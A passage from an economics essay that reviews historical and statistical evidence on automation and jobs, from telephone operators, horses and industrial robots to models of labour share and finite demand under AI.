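AT&T's introduction of the dial is unusually easy to study because the change took minutes in a small city and different cities switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town 10 miles away, in March 1939. City size was by far the best predictor of an early switch, because manual switchboards became unworkable as networks grew. Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the switches. Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

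Following individual operators was harder, because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records. They traced about 27,500 operators to the next census, ten years later, and compared them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years after a census recorded them as operators, women in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than women in cities that kept manual switchboards, a drop of about a third. Few operators in the cities that switched moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still had jobs, those from cities that switched were about 10 points more likely to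 have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and typical pay in their occupations was 5% to 6% lower. These losses would probably have been larger if many operators had not stopped working anyway as they grew older.

The next generation did better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the employment rate of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. They estimate a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9. Because the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points, the result fits full replacement of those jobs best but doesn't firmly rule out little or no replacement.

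Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share of waitresses rose by 0.8 and of typists and secretaries by 0.5. Because such shares always add up to 100%, a fall in one occupation means a rise in others even if fewer young women have work. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which is better evidence that employers created new jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear sign that employers were hiring only because wages had dropped, although young women's occupations paid about 1% less on average after a switch, and 2% less for those aged 20 or under. New jobs seem to have been scarcer in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

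AT&T's slowness to automate probably helped young women move into other work. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the company took nearly a century to automate with a technology invented in the 1880s. Young women could train as typists while other cities still needed operators, and the mechanical switch could not take over typing too.

### Horses

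The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, by Albrecht's figures. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

The number of horses kept rising for decades while machines were taking work from them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. Yet growing numbers of horses pulled cabs, omnibuses and farm machinery. Someone in 1900 could have cited 60 years of data to accuse pessimists of a "lump of equine labor fallacy". Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses in both the city and the countryside. Americans wanted far more transport in 1960 than in 1920, but the extra demand was for cars and lorries.

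Leontief compared human workers to horses several times around 1980. He argued that the ordinary measure of productivity would give no warning that workers were becoming unnecessary. As tractors replaced horses, the harvest per remaining horse rose, so each horse appeared more productive while horses were becoming useless. He saw the same pattern at telephone exchanges, where calls per operator would become infinite when the last operator left.

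In 1982 he explained why the past might be a poor guide (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2016). Earlier machines had replaced muscle, but computers were starting to replace the human nervous system, in services as well as in factories. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983; reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015), he argued that steam power had made workers more valuable because somebody had to guide the machines, and that a machine that could also do the guiding would make them less valuable.

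Leontief thought lower wages would protect workers' jobs only for a while. Smaller rations of oats could likewise only have delayed the replacement of horses, because tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of food. He also expected the growth of service jobs to end. Service employment rises as spending shifts towards services and falls as electronics replace service workers. The shift in spending has to slow once services make up most of the economy, and he thought the job losses would then outweigh the gains.

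What Leontief feared has not happened so far. About 100 million Americans had jobs in 1983, and about 160 million do now. This doesn't refute him, because he gave no date, but computers have clearly left people with more work than he feared. He thought creative imagination was the one human faculty machines could not replace, which looks less certain now than it did then.

Horse numbers are also an imperfect guide to what could happen to workers. Owners stopped breeding horses they didn't need and sent many to slaughter. The human population doesn't shrink to match employers' needs, so a similar fall in demand for workers would lead to lower pay or fewer jobs.

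### How people differ from horses

The most obvious difference between people and horses is that people can learn new work. Albrecht writes that horses basically had one job, and that once engines took it they had no equivalent place to go. Horses that moved from stagecoaches to city omnibuses changed employers more than skills, since they supplied muscle power in both jobs. Displaced spinners could learn to weave, and young women who might have been operators could learn to type. This ability to learn is probably the main reason machines have not displaced people as tractors displaced horses. But it is also the first argument against comparing people to horses that fails if machines can do the new tasks too, perhaps after learning them faster than people can.

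People also decide what to buy, and horses never did. Albrecht builds his main argument on this, using the kind of accounting that made Leontief famous. Take any purchase and trace it back through its suppliers, adding up the human work at each stage. A cup of coffee contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver, the farmer and the people who built the lorry. The total paid to workers then depends on three quantities:

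total pay = total spending × share spent on things that involve human work × labour's share of that spending

Demand for human labour would reach zero only if none of the money people spend paid for human work at any stage of production. Automating most products would not be enough, because buyers would spend some of the money they saved on products that still needed human work. In Albrecht's example, AI fully automates 85% of the economy, and the remaining 15% of spending goes to things such as elder care, live performance and skilled trades, where at least 30% of the price pays for human work. Labour's share of all spending is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%.

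He presents 4.5% as a lower bound, but it is one only if the 15% and the 30% both hold. If machines can provide elder care and repair roofs, and customers don't mind, both numbers can fall further. Albrecht accepts this, writing that if AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage leads to 100% AI. He disagrees with people who assume that AI will become a perfect substitute. As evidence that it hasn't yet, he notes that workers receive 67% of the value added in the American industries that buy the most software, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. That is a fair reply to the claim that digital tools always drive out labour, but people had to operate most of that software, so the figures are weak evidence about software that works by itself.

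Zero is also a very strict definition of collapse. By that definition, the horse population didn't collapse either, since about a tenth of it was left in 1960. A fall in labour's share from 60% to 4.5% would be proportionally larger than the fall in the number of horses. Albrecht points out that total spending might grow too, but the economy would have to become more than 13 times as large to bring workers' combined pay back to its old level.

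Brynjolfsson and McAfee are more doubtful that consumers' wants will protect jobs, since even endless demand for transport would not have helped horses. They make an exception for things people want from other people, such as sport, hospitality, teaching and therapy. This demand would remain even if machines could do every task, but the amount of work it provided would depend on how much of their income people chose to spend on it.

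People, unlike horses, can also protect themselves by owning capital. Someone with shares in a tractor company will receive an income from them whether or not anyone needs human labour. This protection would remain even if machines could do all human work, and might become stronger, since owners would receive most of what the machines produced. But many people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has rarely held much more than 5% of total wealth in any known society. Ricardo had already seen that people without capital would have nothing to live on. A government could spread ownership more widely. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, which came to $1,884 each in 2014. Such payments would replace some lost income, but they would not create jobs or raise labour's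 share of income.

Leontief himself wrote in 1979 that human beings "are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He added in 1983 that if horses had been able to vote, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture at public expense. He wanted governments to shorten working hours and supplement wages with income from outside the market. Voters could also restrict certain machines, which would protect jobs directly but keep some goods from getting cheaper. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt if governments ignore them.

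People also keep these powers if machines can do all the new tasks, because having them doesn't require being better than a machine at anything. But the powers depend on political institutions. The handloom weavers could reason as well as anyone, and they petitioned Parliament repeatedly while their pay collapsed. Parliament did little for the weavers, however. Fewer than 10% of British men had the vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together.

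## Statistical studies of machines and employment

Famous cases such as the handloom weavers and telephone operators can't show what usually happens when machines arrive, so economists have compared large numbers of regions, industries and occupations. They look at whether those that adopted more machinery lost jobs or pay relative to the rest. The comparisons show fairly clearly that machines take work from some people. They are much weaker evidence about total employment, because customers, workers and money move between the places and industries being compared.

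### Production as a set of tasks

Bessen's model treats weaving as a single activity that machines make more productive. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) instead divides production into tasks, such as welding, painting and inspecting a car. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when automation moves tasks from people to machines. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks as automation lowers costs and raises output. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

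A simple identity shows how these effects combine:

total pay = labour share × output

Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60% of it. Automation then lowers their share to 54%, so their total pay rises only if output grows to more than 111. If new tasks raise the share back to 57%, output needs to reach only about 105. Demand for labour therefore rises when output grows proportionally more than the labour share falls. This can mean more jobs or higher wages.

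How much output grows depends on how much money the machines save. If a person does a task for $20 and a robot does it for $14, the saving is 30%. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, build a model around this saving. In its simplest form, wages and robot prices stay the same, and firms can't add to their buildings and other equipment. Automating 1% of tasks removes 1% of the labour. It also makes the work as a whole 0.3% cheaper, so firms expand until their buildings and equipment hold them back. If π is the saving and *c* is the share of income that goes to buildings and equipment, demand for labour changes by

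(π/c − 1)%

Labour demand rises only if π, the saving from using robots, is larger than *c*, which is about a third in their calculations. Machines therefore harm workers most when they are barely cheaper than the people they replace. A 30% saving reduces demand for labour by about 0.1%, and a 40% saving raises it by about 0.2%. If robots become more expensive as local firms buy more of them, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, the saving has to exceed 60% for labour demand to rise. If firms can also add buildings and equipment, a smaller saving is enough.

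Acemoglu and Restrepo also used American industry data to estimate how the effects had changed. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They infer displacement and reinstatement largely from changes in each industry's labour share, so if the share fell because firms gained market power, they could mistake this for automation.

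### Robots in American local labour markets

For *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They counted only industrial robots, meaning machines that need no operator and that firms can reprogram for several manual tasks. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States gained about one such robot for every thousand workers. The car industry had 38% of them.

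Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries. If an industry adds 20 robots per thousand workers and employs 5% of a zone's workforce, it adds one robot per thousand workers to the zone's exposure. American firms might buy robots because of other changes in their industry, such as a dispute with workers, and those changes could themselves affect employment. To reduce this problem, they based their estimates on the growth of robot use in the same industries in five European countries.

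Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with other zones. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Many of these jobs were outside the factories, because people who lost work or pay spent less in local shops and hired fewer builders. In one breakdown, manufacturing accounted for 0.16 points of a total fall of 0.45 points. They expected gains for some groups but found none locally, even among people with master's degrees or doctorates.

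Several checks support the result. Before 1990, the zones later most exposed to robots followed much the same trends as the others. Leaving out Detroit, the most exposed zone, or allowing for imports from China makes little difference, though those imports had an effect about two and a half times as large as that of robots. Other computer equipment had no similar effect. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the estimated effect on employment was about 40% smaller and the effect on wages about 40% larger. They suggest that wages kept adjusting and some of the lost jobs came back, so a study of employment alone would have missed much of the later damage.

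### From a town to a country

Adding up these local losses doesn't give the national total. Robots might remove 100 jobs in one town, while the cheaper goods they make leave people in a second town of the same size with more money to spend, which creates 60 jobs there. Comparing the towns would show the first doing worse by 160 jobs, although the country had lost only 40. If the second town gained 130 jobs instead, the gap between the towns would be 230 jobs, even though the country had gained 30.

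The comparison can also understate the harm if laid-off workers move to the second town and push down wages there, because the two towns will then look more alike. An effect that is the same everywhere will not show up in the comparison at all.

The national estimates are far less certain than the local ones because they depend on assumptions about how towns trade with one another and share profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assumed that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%. On these assumptions, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42%. An earlier version of the paper, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017), had almost the same local estimate, at 0.37 points, but its preferred national estimate was 0.34 points, and other assumptions gave figures as low as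 0.18.

Comparisons between industries have the same weakness, since a welder who loses his job at a car plant may find work in a restaurant.

### Robots in 17 countries

In *Robots at work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour and lowered the prices of the industries' products. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment declined. *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), an early summary of their results, also reports higher wages and no significant change in labour's share of income.

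| | Acemoglu and Restrepo | Graetz and Michaels |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | 722 American commuting zones | Industries in 17 countries |
| Employment | Fell in exposed zones | No significant fall |
| Pay | Fell in exposed zones | Rose |
| Labour share | Fell in industries that adopted more robots | No significant change |

The two studies use the same source of robot data, so most of the difference must come from the countries they cover and the comparisons they make. If a laid-off welder stops eating out, a comparison of towns attributes the restaurant's losses to robots, but a comparison of industries doesn't, because the restaurant has no robots. Finding no significant fall also doesn't rule out a small one. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate of 0.2 points would be hard to detect in most data.

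Graetz and Michaels's results are also less secure than they first appeared. *Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2021) reanalysed the same data and found that the effects came from comparing manufacturing with industries that hardly use robots, such as education and farming. Manufacturing industries gained an average of about 2 robots per million hours worked, and the others gained less than 0.1. Many things besides robots could explain why car manufacturing and education developed differently. Within manufacturing alone, the link between robots and productivity almost vanished, as did the decline in low-skilled work.

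Graetz and Michaels also measured the growth in each industry's robot use by its rank instead of by the number of robots. Ranking treats the gap between the 5th percentile and the median as equal to the gap between the median and the 95th, although the second gap was almost 90 times as large in number of robots. When Bekhtiar and colleagues allowed for the age and sex of the workforce, the productivity gains in manufacturing reappeared, but the effect on wages turned negative. They found no significant effects for 2008 to 2015. The 17-country study is therefore weak evidence that robots raised pay, and it does not settle how they affected total employment.

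### How often studies find net losses

The broadest review is *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022), which covers 127 studies of technology and employment in developed countries since the 1980s, selected from 8,748 publications. Among the studies that looked at the net effect on employment, 29% found a gain and 18% a loss. Another 18% found weak or inconclusive effects, and in the remaining 35% the effect depended on the technology or the group of workers.

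Hötte and colleagues conclude that new work typically more than offsets the work that technology displaces, and that fears of widespread technological unemployment have had no empirical basis so far. They are more cautious about whether the net effect is positive. Their first conclusion relies heavily on counting studies. About 69 studies support a displacement effect, about 64 support reinstatement, and about 23 support a gain through higher real incomes. But one study can appear in all three counts, and the counts don't measure the size of the effects, so ten studies that each find a small gain may not offset one that finds a large loss.

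The tests for job creation were also easy to pass. A study counted as support for reinstatement if at least one group of workers gained, and as support for the income effect if it showed higher productivity, even if this led to no hiring. The 29% and 18% figures are more useful because they refer to the net effect. Net losses are less common than net gains in this literature, but they aren't rare.

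The effect on jobs also depends on the type of technology. Firms that introduced new products mostly added jobs, while the results for new production methods were mixed. This fits the task framework, since a new product usually brings new tasks and a new production method often removes old ones. Studies that measured technology by productivity growth tended to find net job losses. Across most types of technology, skilled and service workers did better than low-skilled and factory workers.

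### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

Reinstatement is harder to measure than displacement, because new tasks can appear far from the factory that bought the robots. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller looked for it in the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's descriptions of their work. They counted a title as new when it first appeared in an updated list. They found that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. The lists had no web designers before 1990 and no data scientists before 2018.

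The four economists also matched patents to occupations. They separated inventions that improve or extend what an occupation produces from inventions that do its workers' tasks. The first kind led to new job titles and higher demand for workers, and the second kind reduced both. Until 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, most has been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. They found that the harm from automation had grown since 1980, while the benefit from the other inventions had not. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from industry data, and this agreement makes it more credible that the balance has moved against workers.

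The 60% figure measures turnover, not a net gain in jobs. Some new job titles are narrower versions of old occupations, and many people who hold them would have had other work anyway. The new jobs also tend to go to people other than those who lost the old ones, as happened with the telephone operators. Autor and Thompson note that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

### When machines take over part of a job

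The census titles show where new work appears, but machines also change the value of the work that remains in old jobs. Autor and Thompson compare two jobs that machines changed in this way, accounting clerk and inventory clerk. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. Total pay, which is wages multiplied by the number of workers, fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. Total pay in a job can therefore rise greatly while wages fall, if the job becomes easy enough for many more people to do.

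Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic, leaving them the harder work of reconciling accounts. In warehouses, it took over tracking and pricing, leaving workers mainly to count stock and fill shelves. To see whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson examined 303 occupations, measuring each task's expertise by how specialised the words in its description were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall because fewer people qualified. When an occupation simply lost tasks, both wages and employment fell, consistent with the displacement effect.

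Unusual words are an imperfect measure of skill because some trades use more jargon than others. Even so, the results help explain why studies of routine work found falling employment but no consistent fall in wages. The effect can also reverse within one occupation. Amazon's systems first removed the skilled parts of warehouse work, and its robots may now remove the simple parts, leaving fewer but better-paid jobs. Both outcomes require that people still do some of the job.

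### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

Dividing total pay by the hours people work gives the average hourly wage:

w = λ × Y/L

Here λ is the labour share, *Y* is output and *L* is hours of work. Automation lowers λ but can raise output per hour, so wages can rise or fall. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) ask which labour share would maximise wages. They assume that firms compete and that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Output per hour then depends only on the labour share and on *k*, capital per hour of work, so the wage-maximising share depends only on *k*. If the actual share is higher, further automation raises wages.

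In the simplest case of their model, output per hour is A·k^(1 − λ), where *A* is overall productivity. The wage is then

w = λ · A · k^(1 − λ)

A lower λ gives workers a smaller share of output but makes output depend more on capital. When capital is plentiful, the second effect can outweigh the first and raise wages. For values of *k* above about 2.7, the wage is highest when λ = 1/ln k.

Autor and Kausik fit a more flexible version to data from the United States, Japan and ten European countries, and estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve. In the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share raises wages by about 2.4%. The share fell by about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, which they estimate accounted for about 16% of real wage growth. In the other countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced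 wage growth by about 6%.

These numbers have a serious weakness, because the answer depends on the units used to measure capital. For example, we can apply the simple formula to an economy with $240 of capital per hour of work.

| Unit of capital | k | Wage-maximising labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Cents | 24,000 | 10% |
| Dollars | 240 | 18% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.24 | 100% |

The economy is the same in every row. In the first two rows, automation would raise wages at any labour share seen in a rich country, and in the last it would always lower them. The answers differ because the formula holds *A* constant as the labour share changes, and what it means to hold *A* constant depends on the unit. Choosing dollars means assuming how much more a given stock of capital produces when it takes over more tasks. The American estimate is close to the simple case, so it has the same problem.

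The historical data do little to test that assumption, because Autor and Kausik fix the main term in their regression, (1 − λ) ln k, in advance and estimate only a correction to it. Their narrow margin of error, about 0.08 either side of 2.4, covers only the uncertainty in that correction. The 16% is therefore better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

Even without the estimate, the labour share can fall while wages rise, as happened in the United States over those 65 years. But Autor and Kausik say that if the share fell because firms gained market power, that would lower wages directly, with no extra output to make up for it. Their result also concerns average pay for a given amount of work, not how many people have jobs, and some workers can lose while the average rises. In their model, wages fall to zero when the labour share does, so automation can raise wages only up to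 a point.

### New tasks that machines can also do

In all these studies, people still did most of the new tasks. An industrial robot could weld or pack boxes, but people had to install, program and repair it. Hötte and colleagues think most of the jobs robots created were in making and maintaining them. If robots had been able to maintain one another, the same factories would have created fewer jobs, but no regression on data from 1990 to 2007 can show how many fewer.

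Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of robots can't be used to predict what share of new tasks will go to people, because it assumes that people do every task that is not yet automated. Census job titles can't be used to measure this share either, because nobody gets a job title for a new task that a machine does from the start. The share could therefore fall for years before the list of titles showed it.

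Extending the estimates to far larger numbers of machines is risky for a similar reason. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that 5.25 more robots per thousand workers would lower the share of Americans in work by about 1 percentage point, but they warned that employment and wages might respond differently once robots became widespread. Their calculation assumes that each additional robot would have the same effect as the first ones, which were introduced when people could still move to other tasks.

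Chess shows how briefly people can remain useful alongside an improving machine. Autor and Thompson recall that teams of people and computers once beat both the best players and the best programs, but the programs then improved so much that human partners no longer helped. They expect most adults in 2030 to have jobs much like today's, but are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

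## Whether human demand is finite

So far, people who saved money on cloth, food or phone calls have soon found something else to buy. The claim that demand is finite suggests this could stop, but people use the phrase to mean three different things:

- People tire of one good, such as bread.
- People tire of all goods together.
- People who have lost their wages cannot pay for what they want.

If people want less bread, bakers may lose their jobs while other trades hire. If people want less of everything, they might happily work less. But bakeries can also close because people can't afford bread, leaving their former customers hungry.

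### Tiring of one good

In 1857, the German statistician Ernst Engel examined how 199 Belgian working-class families spent their money. He found that the poorer a family was, the larger the share of its budget it spent on food. Economists call this Engel's law, and repeated confirmation in later studies has made it one of the best-established findings in economics.

| | On poor relief | Poor but independent | Comfortable |
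|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending (francs) | 649 | 845 | 1,214 |
| Share spent on nourishment | 71% | 67% | 62% |
| Spending on nourishment (francs) | 460 | 569 | 758 |
| Share spent on clothing | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Share spent on health and recreation | 1.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% |

The comfortable families spent a smaller share of their budgets on food than the families on poor relief, but about 65% more money. Engel's law therefore means that demand for food grows more slowly than income, which is a weaker claim than that it eventually stops growing.

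As incomes rise, spending shifts from food and other farm goods to manufactures and then to services. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) estimated these shifts using household data from the United States and India and national data for 39 countries.

There is also evidence that spending on many goods levels off as income rises. In *The evolution of Engel curves and its implications for structural change theory*, Moneta and Chai (2014) used British household surveys to plot spending on each type of good against income. For a wide range of goods and services, the curve flattened at high incomes. But the curves also moved over time, so a flat curve in one year was a poor guide to later demand. In 1968, for example, spending on leisure services stopped rising beyond a certain income, but later surveys didn't show this limit, probably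 because there were new kinds of leisure to buy.

The economist Kiminori Matsuyama assumed an extreme form of satiation in a 2002 model of mass consumption, in which households buy goods in a fixed order and want only one of each. Suppose food costs $100 a week, a washing machine $40 and a car $80. A rich household with $250 buys all three, a middle-income household with $150 buys food and a washing machine, and a poor household with $110 buys only food. As firms make more of a good, they learn to make it more cheaply. If the washing machine drops to $10, the poor household can buy one, and the middle-income household has $40 left over. If the car then drops to $40, the middle-income household buys one. The cheaper washing machine has raised demand for cars, although nobody wants a second washing machine.

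In Matsuyama's model, this process can stall if incomes are too equal or too unequal. If incomes are too equal, nobody can afford a new good while it is still expensive, so firms never learn to make it cheaply. If incomes are too unequal, prices may never fall far enough for the poor to buy it. Total demand can keep growing even though demand for each good is limited, but only while there is a next good on the list and enough people can afford it.

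### Tiring of everything

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes divided human needs into absolute and relative ones. We feel absolute needs, such as the need for food or warmth, whatever other people have. We feel relative needs only if meeting them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". Keynes accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, but thought that within a century people might meet their absolute needs and prefer to spend their energies on other things.

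Keynes didn't think this would be bad for workers. He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher by 2030, described technological unemployment as a "temporary phase of maladjustment", and wanted people to share the remaining work as widely as possible. He worried instead about how people would fill their free time.

People have kept working far longer hours than Keynes expected. One possible reason is that absolute needs grew to include things nobody in 1930 could have wanted, such as heart transplants and mobile phones. Another is that relative needs take up more of people's income than he allowed for. If everyone wants a bigger house than their neighbours have, enlarging every house leaves them all as dissatisfied as before, so demand for building need never end. Robots could meet that demand, because the advantage of having a bigger house doesn't depend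 on who built it.

New goods might prevent general satiation, but markets don't necessarily supply enough of them. Saint-Paul (2017), in *Secular Satiation*, studies a model in which people can have enough of any one good but always gain from greater variety. The satisfaction from an amount *c* of a good is

u = c − βc²/2

where β sets how quickly people tire of it. Satisfaction stops rising at c = 1/β. Suppose people have exactly this much of each of 100 goods. If they gave up 1% of each, they would hardly notice, because the last 1% adds almost nothing. The resources they saved could supply one entirely new good. With this formula, the new good adds 100 times as much satisfaction as people lose on the old ones, before counting the cost of inventing it.

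A planner would therefore always pay for more inventions. Firms might not, because they compare market prices, which depend on what goods cost to make and don't show that people gain nothing from having more of the existing ones. Invention also depends on expectations. If people expect many new goods, they save more to buy them later, which lowers interest rates and makes inventing cheaper. If they expect few, they save less and fewer new goods appear. The same economy can thus become what Saint-Paul calls a "consumption society", with long hours and fast growth, or a "leisure society", in which working time falls towards zero and output grows more slowly.

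In the leisure society, people stop working because they already have enough. The typical person in the model owns the economy's capital and so keeps an income without a job. When Saint-Paul lets people differ in how patient they are, the most patient save until they have everything they want, and the others end up with almost no wealth and consume almost nothing. No real economy has yet become satiated, so these results are still theoretical.

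### Wanting things without being able to pay

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028, popularised the fear that customers will have no money to spend. The investment research firm wrote it with the entrepreneur Alap Shah. It was so widely read that it may have helped cause a fall in share prices that week, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). In Fortune, Brady (2026) describes the memo's question as what happens if AI is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand".

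In the story, companies replace well-paid office workers with AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and others like her push down pay in the jobs they move to. They all spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose sales and try to protect their profits by replacing more workers. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Citrini calls AI's output "ghost GDP", because it appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

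Citrini Research describes its story as "a scenario, not a prediction". In it, the damage from white-collar job losses spreads quickly because the people losing their jobs are big spenders. By Citrini's figures, the top 10% of American earners do more than half of all consumer spending, so in the scenario a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%.

In one of Citrini's own examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its employees lose $30 million, its AI suppliers receive an extra $15 million, and its owners keep the other $15 million if sales hold up. No income has disappeared, so total spending falls only if the suppliers and owners spend or invest less of this money than the employees would have.

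Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) makes a similar argument in a reply to Citrini, using an identity from national accounting:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

If measured output rises, some type of spending must rise too, so output can't boom while total demand collapses. Flight accepts that owners spend a smaller part of their income than workers do, but points out that they can still invest that income or pay it out, and governments can tax it. For demand to stay low, he argues, AI would have to replace nearly all labour, investment opportunities would have to run out, and governments would have to do nothing.

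This is a good answer to the idea of ghost GDP, but the identity also holds when output and spending fall together, as they eventually do in Citrini's story. The identity doesn't show whether the owners' spending and investment would be enough to prevent that fall.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas imagines an island whose 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 of each a day and wants no more. When machines take over only the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and can afford more fish than before. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing and can't buy the food they still want. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the island's economy shrinks because only the owners have money to spend and they want just 200.

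Imas also gives a version with numbers, in which spending determines output:

Y = B/(1 − m)

*Y* is output, *B* is the basic amount people consume whatever their income, and *m* is the fraction of each extra dollar of income they spend. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. The table shows what happens if AI cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 5%. Cheaper goods raise basic consumption only slightly because people are close to having enough.

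| | Labour share | m | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | 0.62 | 38 | 100 |
| After AI | 5% | 0.235 | 40 | 52 |

This version is surely too pessimistic. With these numbers, output falls whenever the labour share drops below about 57%. By Citrini's figures, the American labour share fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024 while the economy grew enormously.

The simple version leaves out investment, so any money that owners don't spend drops out of demand. When Imas adds investment, it would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100. Lower interest rates would encourage some of this, but they can fall only so far, and firms have little reason to build factories if they expect few customers. In his example, output drops to about 37. Imas still thinks AI is unlikely to shrink the economy, because he expects the labour share to fall less and more slowly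 than in the example, and he thinks wealthy owners would find new things to buy. He thinks it more plausible that growth will be slower than people expect from AI.

Governments could also support demand by giving money to people who will spend it. Imas favours a national investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen. In Citrini's story, the American government is slow to act, partly because most of its revenue comes from taxes on people's earnings, so it collects less just as more people need help. Politicians discuss a tax on AI computing but can't agree.

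Payments to citizens would bring back customers, but not necessarily jobs. If the owners shared their income with everyone on the island, the machines would run at full speed, but nobody would go back to work in the coconut groves.

### When people have enough machine-made goods

Machines on the island can provide everything that anyone wants. Satiation has a very different effect if people can still provide something that machines can't, such as live music by human performers. The economist Philip Trammell gives an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A person's well-being is

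u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

*K* is the amount of machine-made goods per person, *L* is the amount of human work that each person enjoys, and e is about 2.72. Both parts of the formula level off, so machine-made goods can add at most 10 to well-being and human work can add at most 1. People in this economy could therefore live very well without any human work.

The price of each good is proportional to the value of one more unit of it. For machine-made goods this value is 10e^−K, and for human work it is e^−L. Machines can multiply, but there is only one worker per person, so we can hold *L* at 1. Labour's share of all spending is then

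e^−1/(e^−1 + 10K·e^−K)

| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Total spent on them | Total spent on human work | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

When *K* rises from 1 to 5, people have five times as many machine-made goods, but the price of each falls to about a fifty-fifth of what it was. Total spending on them therefore falls, as spending on cloth did once people had enough clothes. The value of human work stays the same, so it takes up a growing share of people's budgets. Pay also rises when measured in machine-made goods, with one unit of work buying a tenth of a unit when *K* is 1 and about 810 units when *K* is 10.

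In this example, workers become rich because people have all the machine-made goods they want, whereas many people expect finite demand to hurt workers. The example leaves out unemployment by assuming that everyone can sell their work. Trammell also points out that a high labour share could go mostly to a few star performers.

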